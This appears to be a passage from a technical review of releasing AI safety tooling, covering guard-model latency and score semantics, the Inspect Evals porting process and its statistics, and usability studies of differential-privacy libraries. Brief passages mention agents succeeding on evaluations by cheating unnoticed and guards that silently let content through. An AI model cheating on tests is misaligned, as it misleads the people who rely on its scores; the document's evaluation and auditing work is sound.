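The Qwen report gives no latency, so *An Introduction to Real-Time Guardrails using Qwen3Guard* (2025) deployed the model and timed it. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a later comparison by the developers of another guard, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard took 153 milliseconds per check and their own model took 14. The developers warn that the times depend on the serving set-up, so only the ratios within their test mean much. Parameter counts are a poor guide to speed, since one guard with a billion parameters took 21 milliseconds while another with 0.6 billion took 37.

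Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* is a better example of how to report such a test, although it was made in partnership with NVIDIA, whose guards are among those compared. It covers 7,232 prompts from three datasets and prints the full prompt or policy for every model that needed one. The latency test sent 20 warm-up requests, then timed requests from start to finish using 450 of the prompts, with the self-hosted models running on B200-class GPUs. An engineer with the same hardware could repeat the measurement, but she would also want to measure latency under load, because this test sent only one request at a time.

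### What a common interface can and can't do

The Columbia Convening, a 2024 workshop organised by Mozilla and Columbia University, produced an inventory of content filters. François and colleagues recorded each tool's openness, licence, size, output format, context window and documentation. Users have to look all of these up because they vary, sometimes within one family. For example, the two sizes of Llama Guard 3 come under different versions of Meta's licence. The participants also found that each filter covered only some kinds of harm, mostly in English text chats, and that people had to relabel data before combining it because there was no standard set of categories.

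Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library does some of this work. *Introducing any-guardrail* explains that each guard prepares the input, runs the model and interprets the output in its own way, and that the library implements all three steps for each one. An engineer can try another guard by changing a name in her code. If the library finds no verdict in the output of Qwen3Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard, it blocks the content, so the missing "Safety:" line in the earlier example would no longer let everything through.

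Every guard returns the same kind of object, described in *Types*. It always has a field called *valid*, which is true or false. The other fields, including the score, the categories and the explanation, may be empty. Even a field that two guards both fill in may not mean the same thing. For ShieldGemma, the score is a probability calculated from the model's raw scores *y* and *n* for the words "Yes" and "No":

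*p = eʸ / (eʸ + eⁿ)*

If *y* is 2 and *n* is 1, ShieldGemma's score is 0.73, and the default threshold is 0.5. For Qwen3Guard, the library assigns 0 to safe, 0.5 to controversial and 1 to unsafe. Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard get no score. If the engineer blocks everything that scores above 0.7, ShieldGemma will let somewhat more through than it does at the default threshold, and Qwen3Guard will in effect run in loose mode. With Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, the comparison will crash unless her code treats a missing score as zero, in which case it will block nothing.

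The same score can mean different things in different releases of a product. Fiddler, which sells monitoring software, recalibrated its safety model in release 26.13 so that 0.5 became the default threshold for all 11 of its scores. Customers who had tuned thresholds for an earlier release would have to retune them after upgrading.

The models also take different inputs. The library's versions of Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard can check a reply together with its prompt. Its version of ShieldGemma accepts only a prompt, and gpt-oss-safeguard requires the engineer to put the conversation into the text. When Qwen3Guard checks a reply, its list of categories also includes an entry for refusals, so code that blocks any reply with an entry in that list could block the chatbot's refusals.

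To prevent misleading comparisons, Mozilla.ai says in *Benchmarks & Model Cards* that two of its test scores are comparable only if they share the same dataset revision, label mapping, metric, threshold rule and test software. But the pages for all four guards give the dataset revision as "unspecified". This omission matters because Qwen3Guard's F1 on WildGuardMix is 0.97 on Mozilla.ai's page and at most 0.89 on the WildGuard prompts in Qwen's own report. The two tests may have used different parts of the data.

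Someone also has to update the library as new models come out. It supports Llama Guard 3 but not Llama Guard 4, which also accepts images and needs image-processing packages that the library doesn't install. In *Using Octonous as an AI Safety Engineer*, the core maintainer of any-guardrail says they also work on evaluations, security scans and policy, and sometimes forget to deal with new issues and proposed changes promptly.

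## Inspect Evals: porting published safety tests into one framework

Much like guard models, tests of AI models (also called evaluations) each come with their own code, data format and scoring rules, and often nobody has maintained the code since the paper came out. Inspect Evals collects ports of such tests, including safety tests such as AgentHarm, which measures how well a model's safeguards hold up, and Cybench, which measures hacking skill.

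All of them run in a framework called Inspect. The UK AI Security Institute made Inspect open source in May 2024 and uses it for many of its own tests of frontier models, according to the institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*.

### Task, solver and scorer

An evaluation in Inspect is a task, which combines a dataset with a solver and a scorer. Each row of the dataset has an input and a target, which is the ideal answer or guidance for grading. The solver produces an answer to each input, either with one call to the model or by running an agent that uses tools over many turns. The scorer grades the answer.

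One of the UK AI Security Institute's own examples tests how well a model gives advice on computer security. In outline, the code is:

```python
@task
def security_guide():
    return Task(
        dataset=example_dataset("security_guide"),
        solver=[system_message(SYSTEM_MESSAGE), generate()],
        scorer=model_graded_fact(),
    )
```

One input is a question about how to store passwords securely, and its target mentions strong hashing with salt. The solver adds an instruction to answer briefly, as a security expert, and then calls the model once. A correct answer could be worded in many ways, so the scorer uses a language model to judge whether the answer agrees with the target.

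Because the parts are separate, an engineer can test another model by changing one option in the command, or replace the single call with an agent and keep the questions and the scorer. Inspect can also send its questions to a model running in vLLM, so she can test the system she serves.

### From a paper to a port

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes the first eight months of Inspect Evals, during which the collection grew to more than 70 evaluations. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive worked at Arcadia Impact, the London organisation that managed the collection for the institute. Volunteers contributed many of the ports, working in five-week cohorts with one technical project manager for every 5 to 10 engineers.

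Suppose a research group publishes 1,000 harmful requests and reports that a chat model refuses 70% of them. The maintainers first decide whether to port the test. They prefer tests that other researchers cite, that come from a well-known laboratory or academic group, and that are hard for current models, so a good test from an unknown author would have a low priority. They also want published results, such as the 70% refusal rate, to check the port against.

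The volunteer then studies the test before writing any code. Inspect Evals' *Benchmark Implementation Methodology* lists the questions to answer, such as how the original researchers worded the prompts, how they calculated the score, and what score a trivial program would get. The last question matters here because a program that refuses everything would score 100%. The volunteer writes the answers into a development plan, which the manager and another volunteer review.

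The volunteer next writes the code that loads the data, builds the prompts and grades the replies. They try it on a few requests with a cheap model and write automated tests for any custom parts. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends pinning the dataset to an exact version and adding a "gold" solver, which submits answers already known to be correct. If the gold solver doesn't get full marks, the fault is in the port, and the volunteer can find it without calling the model under test.

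Volunteers work in pairs and run each other's ports on part of the data. Someone also reads the logs to confirm that a capable model or a person could complete the tasks, because a broken tool would make every model look weak. By April 2026, Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* required contributors to submit a quality review, a report on whether the test measures what its name suggests, and an analysis of the models' transcripts. The maintainers recommended using a coding agent for these, but a maintainer still read the code before accepting it.

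Finally, the volunteer compares the port's score with the published one. In 2025, the target was to be within 5%. Abbas and colleagues don't specify whether this means 5 percentage points or 5% of the score, which would be 3.5 points for a score of 70%. Contributors were supposed to run the full dataset where feasible, but they often ran a random subset, limited to $100 or 10 to 20% of the data.

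Scores often fell outside the target, commonly because the original papers did not report settings such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Some reference implementations also had bugs. The volunteer must then choose between copying the bug, which keeps the scores comparable with the paper's, and fixing it, which improves the test but changes its scores. Either choice is defensible if the documentation explains it.

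Abbas and colleagues conclude that the cohorts let them take on more contributions without losing quality. This is the maintainers' own account, though, and it has no comparison group, such as similar ports by people working alone. They also don't report how many ports met the 5% target or how many faults users found later. The account is good evidence of what porting involves, but it can't show that cohorts work better than another arrangement.

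### What a 5-point check can detect

Suppose the volunteer runs 100 of the 1,000 requests, and treats the target as 5 percentage points. If the requests are independent and the true score is 70%, the standard error is

*SE = √(p · (1 − p) / n) = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.046*

or 4.6 points. The 95% interval is 1.96 times as wide in each direction, about 9 points either way, so the margin the volunteer has to check is smaller than the noise. The following table shows how often the check would give the wrong answer, assuming that the published 70% is exact. The faulty port in the last column has a bug that lowers its true score to 60%.

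| Questions | 95% interval | Correct port fails the check | Faulty port passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ± 20 points | 47% | 36% |
| 100 | ± 9 points | 23% | 18% |
| 323 | ± 5 points | 5% | 4% |
| 1,000 | ± 3 points | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

If a correct port fails, a volunteer wastes time looking for a bug that doesn't exist. A faulty port that passes goes into the collection, and everyone who uses it gets the wrong score.

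A smaller fault is harder to find. If the bug lowered the true score by only 5 points, the volunteer would need about 675 questions to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference. And the published score is usually an estimate too. If it came from a separate sample of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference would be

*√(4.6² + 4.6²) = 6.5 points*

and an interval of 5 points either way would take about 646 questions on each side instead of 323.

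Spending limits tightened in 2026. Inspect Evals' *AGENTS.md*, a file of instructions for coding agents, called for results on three models from at least two companies, using the whole dataset or $5 of computing per model, whichever was cheaper. At the file's prices, Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs about half a cent per question if a request takes 200 tokens and the reply 300, so $5 still covers nearly 1,000 short questions. But every model has to answer the same number of questions, so including Gemini 3 Pro would reduce the sample to about 140, on the file's assumption that Gemini's reasoning models use ten times as many tokens.

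An agent that costs $1 per attempt could make only five attempts. The instructions therefore set a minimum of 20 samples, and a contributor who can't run that many should ask the maintainers for help. As the table shows, 20 samples are enough to detect a port that doesn't work at all, but not one whose score is wrong by 10 points.

More money can't always solve the problem, because some tests have few samples. AgentBench, which gives an agent tasks in an operating system, has 26 samples in the UK AI Security Institute's *Evals* listing, so a score of 70% has a standard error of 9 percentage points even on the full set. For tests like this, reading the transcripts is more useful than comparing total scores. The maintainers provide a tool that looks for agents that failed because of a network fault or a badly formatted answer, and for agents that succeeded by cheating.

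### Comparing question by question

The total score discards useful information, because the original and the port ask the same questions. In a paired comparison, the volunteer calculates the difference *dᵢ* between the two scores on each question *i*. With *N* questions, the standard error of the average difference is

*SE = SD(d) / √N*

where *SD(d)* is the standard deviation of the differences. Abbas and colleagues recommend this for comparing two models, but it works equally well for comparing two versions of a test on one model.

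Suppose the original records 70 refusals in 100 requests and the port records 60. If the volunteer treats these totals as independent, the 95% interval for the port's score runs from 23 points lower to 3 points higher, so the 10-point gap could be chance. Now suppose the volunteer has the individual results, and the port missed 10 refusals that the original counted but found no new ones. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.30, which gives a standard error of 3 points and a 95% interval from 16 to 4 points lower. The port almost certainly has a fault, and the volunteer can look for it in the ten transcripts where the results differ.

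Pairing also makes it worthwhile to repeat the test. Abbas and colleagues use a rule from the statistician Evan Miller for how many times, *K*, to ask each question:

*E[σᵢ²] / K ≪ Var(x̄)*

The left side is the variation between a model's answers to the same question, averaged over the questions and divided by the number of repeats. The right side is the variation between questions, some of which are easier than others. Once the left side is much smaller than the right, more repeats hardly help.

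At a score of 70%, the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If 0.05 of this comes from answers changing between runs and 0.16 from differences between questions, asking each of 100 questions five times reduces the 0.05 to 0.01, but the standard error falls only from 4.6 points to 4.1. In a paired comparison, the 0.16 cancels out because both versions use the same questions. Running each version once then gives a standard error of √(0.10 / 100), or 3.2 points. Running each five times gives 1.4 points, which is precise enough to check a 5-point margin.

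The original's individual results can be hard to get, since many papers give only totals. A volunteer who can get the original code to run can produce them by testing the same model with both versions. This costs more, but it removes the problem of unpublished settings because the volunteer chooses the temperature for both. Without the original code, the volunteer can compare only against the published total, and even that is impossible if the companies have withdrawn every model in the paper.

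Some tests use a second model that also has to stay the same. In PaperBench, an agent tries to reproduce a research paper and a judge model grades the attempt. Inspect Evals' *PaperBench* page tells users to keep the judge fixed when they compare agents, and notes that the original study used a January 2025 version of OpenAI's o3-mini. Someone who grades with a newer judge can't tell whether a different score comes from the port or from the judge.

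### What went wrong after the ports were finished

In September 2025, Arcadia Impact asked users for feedback and received detailed replies from eight staff at the British institute and its American counterpart. Its funding proposal, *Inspect Evals*, summarises the problems they reported. Some ports crashed. Others failed silently, for example because a tool was badly configured or a model cheated without anyone noticing. Users didn't fully trust the ports, so they ran their own checks, which duplicated work that a shared collection should save. The sample was small and self-selected, so it can't show how common these faults were, but the respondents were experienced users and had little reason to exaggerate.

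Some ported evaluations that had worked also broke completely when Hugging Face released version 4.0.0 of one of its libraries. Arcadia Impact warns that a changed dependency can also make an evaluation behave differently without anyone noticing. An unnoticed change is worse than a break, because a team might compare two models tested months apart and mistake a change in the software for a difference between the models.

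The maintainers now give each evaluation a version number to guard against this. MLE-Bench, which tests machine learning engineering, might have the version "4-B". The number, called the comparability version, changes when old and new scores may no longer be comparable, and the letter changes when users have to call the test differently. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives an example in which one run used comparability version 3 and a later run used version 4. An engineer would have to read the list of changes before comparing those scores.

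A perfect port also reproduces the original test's flaws. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) used language models to look for faults in 12 multiple-choice tests. It estimates that 47% of the questions in TruthfulQA, the set of common misconceptions that EasySteer's developers used, appear online, where models can find or memorise them. The detector agreed with human annotators on only 71% of the questions in a validation set, so the 47% is rough. Checking that a port matches the published score can't reveal this kind of problem, because it affects the published score too.

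Arcadia Impact valued its work under contract at about £110,000 by autumn 2025, when the collection had more than 90 evaluations. The average of roughly £1,200 per evaluation isn't the price of a port, because the total includes maintenance and leaves out the volunteers' time, and some of the evaluations were older than the contract. Maintenance was already more than the staff could handle. They had asked for funding equivalent to three full-time people and got enough for 1.2. That was about a third less engineering time than they needed to answer most bug reports and proposed changes on schedule. Private donors then provided $50,000 to cover the gap.

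### From one package to a register

By May 2026, the collection had more than 120 evaluations, and the maintainers stopped accepting code for new ones. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that keeping everything in a single package had become unsustainable. Each evaluation should pin its dependencies so that its results are reproducible, but if one needs version 3 of a library and another needs version 4, an engineer can't install both in the same environment. Checking the quality of every submission thoroughly also took too much work.

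Authors now keep a new evaluation in their own repository and add a short file to the Inspect Evals Register. The file points to a commit, a fixed version of the code. Users install that version separately, so an update to one evaluation can't break another. The older evaluations are still in the shared package.

The register checks much less than the earlier process did. Software confirms that the repository is public and that the commit exists. Claude then reads the code to confirm that it defines the tasks it lists, matches its description and does nothing malicious, such as stealing passwords. Entries no longer have to meet the maintainers' quality guidelines, and reporting results is optional. An engineer can therefore probably run a listed test, but she may have to check for herself that it reproduces the paper. The maintainers plan to show how well each entry meets their guidelines,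 which would help her choose.

As of late 2026, Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, maintains the collection. According to the page for the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released in November, only pre-approved contributors can now propose changes. Anyone else who finds a fault reports it and uploads the logs that demonstrate it. This is a sensible request because a log contains the prompts, answers and scores a maintainer needs to tell a faulty port from a weak model.

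The page also gives practical details that research releases often lack. It recommends 100 gigabytes of free disk space for running everything and lists the one evaluation that doesn't work on the newest versions of Python. But the package sets only minimum versions for nearly all its main dependencies, including Inspect itself. It also changes quickly, with release 0.22.0 only two months older, so anyone reporting a score should include the versions of the evaluation and every library.

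### A shared format for results

Even a careful port is hard to check if the original result is only a number in a table. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common file format for results and a public database. By May 2026, the database had more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 tests.

Each record has up to five parts. The first covers who ran the test and whether they developed the model. The second identifies the model and the service or engine that ran it, and the third lists settings such as temperature. The fourth contains the scores and what they mean, including whether a higher number is better. The optional fifth part is a separate file with the prompt, answer and score for every question, which are required for a paired comparison. Software converts logs from Inspect and two other frameworks, so an engineer who uses Inspect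 doesn't have to fill in the format by hand.

The database provides evidence from outside Inspect Evals for the complaint about missing settings. Batzner and colleagues found results in 31 formats. With each format weighted equally, only 23% of results included the temperature, and 27% named the platform that ran the model. These gaps can hide large differences. Different researchers reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B on the knowledge test MMLU because they used different evaluation software.

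To find out why scores differ, the researchers reran 14 tests from HELM, Stanford's evaluation framework, on three models and compared the answers one by one with the official ones. On a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the individual scores matched, which is consistent with ordinary randomness in the models' answers. On another test, the official answers from one model were blank and scored zero, while the new run produced real answers with low scores. A third test couldn't be compared because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows, so the same selection steps picked different examples. All three could have looked like small, unexplained differences if the researchers had compared only the total scores.

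The format accepts incomplete records so that old results can be included, so a valid record may still lack settings that nobody recorded, such as the temperature. Researchers who create a new safety test can avoid this problem by publishing the individual answers and settings, which they already have, with the paper. Anyone who ports the test later can then check the port question by question without getting the original code to run.

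## Privacy and fairness libraries: what happened when practitioners tried them

The maintainers of Inspect Evals found out about silent failures by asking their users. Researchers who study privacy libraries gave practitioners a task, watched their screens and checked their answers. The results are the most direct evidence on whether defaults, documentation and examples work. In the largest comparison of libraries, the most satisfied users had all failed to protect the data properly.

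### How differential privacy works

These libraries implement differential privacy, a way to publish statistics about people, or train models on their data, without revealing much about any one of them. Suppose a hospital publishes how many patients in a study have cancer. If the count rises from 100 to 101 on the day John joins, anyone who knows he joined can tell he has cancer. The hospital can prevent this by adding random noise to each count, so it might publish 97 or 104.

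Formally, a method *M* satisfies differential privacy if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's data, and any set *S* of possible results,

*Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]*

The number ε (epsilon) sets how strong the protection is. At ε = 0.1, John's data can make a published result at most 1.105 times as likely as it would be without his data. At ε = 1, the limit is 2.7 times. Many systems also use a very small number δ (delta), which is roughly the probability of a serious leak.

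The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity Δ, the most that one person's data can change the true answer. *Evaluating the Usability of Differential Privacy Tools with Data Practitioners* (Ngong, Stenger and colleagues, 2024) notes that a count has a sensitivity of one. The standard method, explained in an earlier version of the paper, draws noise from a Laplace distribution with scale Δ / ε. At ε = 0.1 the scale for a count is 10, so the published count is off by 10 on average. An error of that size is negligible for a count of 50,000 but makes a count of 12 unusable.

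Each statistic released reveals a little more, and the epsilons add up, so releasing ten statistics at ε = 0.1 uses a total of 1. The privacy budget is the total that the data's owner is willing to use.

### What a library can't safely guess

An average is harder than a count because its sensitivity depends on the data. Gaboardi, Honaker and colleagues (2018) explain in *PSI (Ψ)* that the noise must be proportional to the range of the values divided by the number of people. If 1,000 people have incomes between $0 and $200,000, one person can change the average by at most $200. At ε = 0.5, the noise has a scale of $400.

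The user has to supply that range. If she enters 0 to $10 million to be safe, the scale rises to $20,000 and the average is useless. If she enters 0 to $50,000, the software reduces every higher income to $50,000 and the average comes out too low.

The library can't safely take the range from the smallest and largest values in the data, because those values belong to particular people. *Usable Differential Privacy* (Murtagh, Taylor and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a health dataset with a maximum age of 115. Anyone who learned that number could work out that the oldest living person was in the data, and so perhaps that she had the disease. The user therefore has to choose a range from general knowledge, such as 0 to 150 for ages. No default range would work for every variable, because a sensible range for ages is far too narrow for incomes.

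### Users copied the recommended settings

Murtagh and colleagues tested PSI, a graphical tool for researchers who want to share sensitive data. In the main study, 20 people with data analysis experience worked through 11 tasks on a made-up dataset of 1,000 people. They chose privacy settings, selected statistics, entered ranges and moved the privacy budget between statistics.

Participants had the most trouble with entering ranges. All 20 expressed doubt about what to enter, and nine entered values likely to make a statistic inaccurate. Six had trouble redistributing the privacy budget. The researchers concluded that clearer documentation and examples would have prevented almost all the errors with ranges, and they added both to the tool.

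Epsilon (ε) is the more dangerous setting, but hardly anyone set it wrong. PSI's introductory text recommended ε = 1 for confidential data whose disclosure could do little harm, 0.25 if it could do some, and 0.05 if it was likely to do serious harm. Sixteen of the 20 participants copied a recommended pair of ε and δ exactly, and three more stayed within the recommended limits. The last participant swapped ε and δ, which set the chance of a serious leak to 25%. The researchers then added a check for unsafe values.

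So whoever writes the recommendation in effect makes the decision for most users. This is good if the recommendation suits their data, but they will copy a bad recommendation just as readily. For example, Google's developers tuned a probe's threshold on short prompts. An engineer who installs a probe tuned this way will probably keep the threshold even when her users send long prompts.

The researchers also made it harder for users to make the dangerous choice of raising epsilon. An early version of PSI displayed epsilon on the main screen, where a user who disliked the noise could raise it at once, so they moved it to a separate window behind an inconspicuous button. After one of the five participants in the pilot study copied a range from the raw data, they added a warning in bold next to the box. None of the 20 participants in the main study did the same, though some said they were tempted.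 With so few people in the pilot, the difference could easily be chance, but the remarks about temptation suggest that the warning had some effect.

Users didn't need to understand every concept to complete most of the tasks. Eleven of the 20 said they found the idea of a budget confusing, yet they completed an average of 8.9 of the 11 tasks without a critical error.

### Four libraries, three tasks and one hour

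Most privacy tools are code libraries without a graphical interface. Ngong and colleagues compared four of them: Diffprivlib from IBM, OpenDP from a project based at Harvard, PipelineDP from Google and the nonprofit OpenMined, and Tumult Analytics from the start-up Tumult Labs. They recruited 24 data practitioners, half of whom already knew differential privacy well, and assigned six to each library.

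The data recorded a week of visits to a restaurant. Participants had an hour and a total privacy budget of ε = 1.2 to calculate the number of visits for each weekday and the total and average time visitors spent there. The table includes a satisfaction score out of 100 from a standard questionnaire, on which software of all kinds averages just under 70.

| Library | Tasks completed | Correctness of completed tasks | Times stuck (resolved) | Satisfaction |
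|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffprivlib | All three, by all six users | All totals and averages wrong | 31 (87%) | 63.9 |
| Tumult Analytics | All three, by five of six | All correct | 43 (88%) | 57.6 |
| PipelineDP | First by all six, others by some | Mostly correct | 54 (70%) | 54.5 |
| OpenDP | Second and third by nobody | All correct | 79 (28%) | 38.2 |

The five-out-of-six figure comes from Tumult Labs' *Evaluating the usability of differential privacy tools with data practitioners*, which gives it as 83%. The company has an interest in the result, but the figure fits the researchers' own description.

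All six Diffprivlib users made the same kind of mistake. They calculated the totals in Pandas, a library for working with tables, and used Diffprivlib only to add the noise. They had to enter the sensitivity themselves, and Diffprivlib couldn't check it without the individual visits. If a user enters a sensitivity of 60 minutes and sets ε = 0.4 for the total, the noise has a scale of 60 / 0.4 = 150 minutes. But if one visitor stayed for 240 minutes, that person's real epsilon is 240 / 150 = 1.6, four times what the user intended. The program prints a plausible, noisy total either way. Some of the experts felt uneasy about their choice of sensitivity, but they didn't find the right answer either.

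PipelineDP also failed silently, in a different way, when one expert entered the days of the week as text instead of numbers. The program found no matching visits and returned noise around zero. He remarked that the result was very noisy and moved on. In most software this result would look wrong at once, but users of differential privacy expect the numbers to be off.

By contrast, OpenDP stopped its users from releasing anything unsafe, but they spent nearly 30 minutes on average on the first task. Some error messages came from Rust, the language OpenDP's core is written in, and people who knew only Python could not understand them.

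### Documentation and examples

Participants got stuck on documentation more often than on anything else, 65 times, and solved the problem less than half the time. All four libraries had guides with example code, but participants had trouble finding the examples because the guides' titles used the vocabulary of differential privacy. Someone who wants the average length of a visit may not recognise her problem in a guide to counting queries with the Laplace mechanism. Users also wanted advice on which method to choose, but the documentation mostly explained how to use each one.

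A short tutorial with runnable code, written by the researchers, helped participants most. All 12 experts and nine of the 12 novices said that it helped them. Ordinary users don't get this tutorial, so they would probably do worse than the table suggests. But they would also have more than an hour and could consult sites such as Stack Overflow, which the researchers had ruled out. The researchers rightly ran no statistical tests, because only six people used each library. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, though a difference between nobody and everybody is harder to dismiss.

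DP Wizard, a later tool from the OpenDP project, writes the example for the user. It asks questions in a graphical interface, then generates a notebook, a document of runnable code with comments, for the user's own data. In *Can Graphical Tools Help Analysts Implement Differential Privacy?*, Dibia, Lu and colleagues gave it to 18 people, 12 of whom were not experts. The participants calculated an average and a median in the interface, then edited the notebook to change epsilon and calculate a total.

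All 18 participants finished, a large improvement over using OpenDP by itself, and 17 reused the generated notebook as a template for later tasks. But only five correctly set the contribution bounds, which limit how much of the data can come from one person. If some visitors came five times and the user enters a limit of one, the noise can be a fifth of what it should be, unless the software discards the extra visits. Only four participants could tell whether their edited analysis was right, although 14 felt confident about editing it. Dibia and colleagues write that all participants "correctly completed" the tasks, which is inconsistent with their own counts.

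A worked example therefore seems to help people a lot with getting a program running, but much less with working out which numbers to change. Fifteen participants said that guidance on default settings was missing or insufficient.

### How users decide whether to trust a library

*I inherently just trust that it works* (Song, Sarathy and colleagues, 2024) interviewed five developers of privacy libraries and then watched 17 analysts use one of two libraries. The main task was to calculate an average income with differential privacy.

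When the user doesn't specify a range, Diffprivlib takes it from the data, prints a warning that this leaks private information, and returns the average anyway. OpenDP instead stops with an error until the user supplies a range.

| | OpenDP (8 users) | Diffprivlib (9 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the first attempt | 8 | 3 |
| Average time on the task | 18.4 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Average number of errors encountered | 7.3 | 1.5 |

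If the libraries were equally safe, a gap as large as 8 of 8 against 3 of 9 would arise by chance less than once in a hundred studies. But there are reasons for caution, because two of the OpenDP users needed a lot of help, and the paper describes the assignment of people to libraries as random in one place and deliberate in another. One of the researchers also develops one of the libraries, and the participants came from OpenDP's mailing list. Still, the result agrees with that of Ngong and colleagues, who worked at a different university and used different tasks.

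Five of the nine Diffprivlib users triggered the warning about the range. Two users overlooked it until a researcher pointed it out, and others with little experience misunderstood it or thought it unimportant. One reasoned that the largest value in the data was a fairly good limit, but using that value reveals information about the data because it matches the true maximum exactly. All six users who got the task wrong realised their mistake only after the researchers prompted them.

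Song and colleagues also tested whether users would notice an error in Diffprivlib. Its function for averaging a column with missing values leaves those values out of the average but counts them when calculating the sensitivity. If half of 1,000 incomes are missing, the library divides the range by 1,000 instead of 500, so it adds half the noise it should. None of the nine users noticed this from the documentation or their first results. After the researchers had them plot many repeated results, they could see that something was different, but only two looked at the source code and only one found the cause.

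So users mostly judged correctness by indirect signs. They trusted a library more if its documentation linked to research papers, although nobody clicked on the links. Several said that open code or the support of a university such as Harvard reassured them. Two liked OpenDP's page of known limitations because it showed that the developers knew where the software departs from the theory. One person ran the same calculation repeatedly to see whether the results varied enough. With real data, this would have weakened the protection, since every run uses up some of the privacy budget.

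The trust is only partly deserved. *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* (2022) reports that essentially all the libraries of the time added too little noise. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) reports an audit that again found privacy bugs in major libraries. The mathematics was generally sound, but programmers made errors when implementing it.

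The audit also recommends that libraries state what they mean by two datasets differing by one person. Some libraries calibrate the noise for adding or removing a person, others for replacing one person with another. In a table of visitors by age group, removing a person changes one count by one, but replacing a person can change two counts, so the second definition needs twice as much noise. A user can't tell from the output which definition the library used, but one line of documentation would make this clear.

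### Fairness toolkits

Fairness toolkits measure whether a model treats groups of people differently, and they too depend on choices that only the user can make. Suppose a bank's model approves 80% of the men who would repay a loan and 80% of the women who would, but 60% of all male applicants and 48% of all female applicants. The model is fair by the first measure but not by the second. A toolkit can calculate both, but the user has to determine which one matters to the bank or to a court.

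In *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, Lee and Singh (2021) compared six fairness toolkits with the needs practitioners described in a focus group, interviews and a survey, and found several gaps. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng and colleagues (2022) had practitioners think aloud while they worked with a toolkit. They recommend more help with fitting an analysis to its context and explaining the results to colleagues. Both studies are better evidence of what practitioners want than of how often they get an answer wrong, because fairness has no equivalent of the reference solutions the privacy researchers used.

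### Do easier tools invite careless use?

Diffprivlib gives some reason to doubt the value of packaging. Its developers modelled it on libraries that data scientists already know. People finished quickly with it and liked it best, but they also made the most serious mistakes. A harder library might have led them to consult an expert, or at least to stop and think.

The usual reply is that developers can package warnings and checks along with everything else. The studies support this for checks that stop the program and much less for warnings. Diffprivlib had a warning, and it didn't prevent most of the errors in the study by Song and colleagues. In the restaurant study it never appeared, because the mistake happened in Pandas, outside the library's view. Tumult Analytics and OpenDP avoid that problem by requiring users to hand over the data itself in a protected form, and every completed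 answer with either was correct. (The paper says the same of PipelineDP's protections, but Ngong and colleagues' conference slides list it as not preventing violations.)

Stopping the program has drawbacks too. None of the OpenDP users in either study got past the first task, and one said that by that point he would have given up. A team that gives up may well publish the data with no protection or write its own method. An error can also push people toward the unsafe choice. One developer interviewed by Song and colleagues expected that a user required to enter a range would privately look up the smallest and largest values and type them in. The library would accept them without raising an error. Most analysts are trained to look at their data, and the 19 non-experts in *Don't Look at the Data!* (2023) also struggled not to.

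Tumult Analytics is the best evidence that a tool can be both easy to use and safe. Its commands resemble those of Spark, a widely used system for large datasets, and it makes users set the total privacy budget and each query's share. Five of six users got everything right. Song and colleagues point out that Tumult handles only tables, which makes its problem easier than a general library's. They also suggest improving the error message for a missing range by offering to use part of the budget to estimate the range safely, so that users can continue without cheating.

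The objection is therefore right about tools that are merely easy to use, and a developer who measured only completion and satisfaction would have chosen the worst of the four designs. But this doesn't show that difficulty protects users. The OpenDP users were safe because the library checked their work, and their extra trouble with its error messages and vocabulary didn't make them safer.

None of the participants in these studies used a probe, a guard model or a steering vector, so applying the results to such tools is an inference. It seems reasonable where the tools fail silently in the same way. A guard that treats a missing verdict as "safe" behaves like Diffprivlib when no range is given, while Mozilla.ai's library, which blocks the content when the verdict is missing, behaves like OpenDP. The inference is weaker for settings such as a detector's threshold, because no formula gives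 the right value and engineers can learn from users' complaints about false alarms. However, users don't complain about missed attacks, just as they don't complain about too little noise.

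## The smallest release that is enough

None of the six cases had all six elements at the start. The table lists what each case offered, what was missing, who supplied it and what happened next.

| Case | Had | Missing | Who supplied it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | Training formulas, one constitution, cost figures | Code, trained weights, test inputs with scores | Astroware AI, for prompts only | The open version has no cascade, so outsiders still lack the low running cost |
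| Gemini probes | Formulas, main settings, relative costs | Code, trained probes, difficult test prompts | Nobody outside Google | Google deployed probes, but outsiders can't check a copy against the reported errors |
| vLLM plug-ins | Installable code, compatibility, speed tests | Thresholds, error rates, trained files for most models | EasySteer's developers, for some steering vectors | An engineer can run a detector without knowing when to block |
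| Guard models | Weights, prompt templates, set-up guides | Comparable scores, error rates on ordinary traffic, often latency | Mozilla.ai and other testers, in part | Installation is easy, but a new guard can change what a score means |
| Inspect Evals | Installable code, checks, documentation | The original papers' settings and individual answers | Volunteers, who rewrote and reran the tests | More than 120 tests run in one framework, some with silent faults |
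| Privacy and fairness libraries | Installable code, examples, some defaults | A safe range for the user's own data, help with choosing it | Researchers, with a tutorial; some libraries, with a check that stops the program | Diffprivlib's users finished the restaurant tasks and got every total wrong |

Missing code mostly slowed people down, but missing numbers, such as a threshold, a range or an expected score, led to wrong results that nobody noticed. Neither a coding agent nor an engineer can work out from a paper what score a correct installation should produce. The smallest useful release should therefore start with the numbers that only the method's inventors have.

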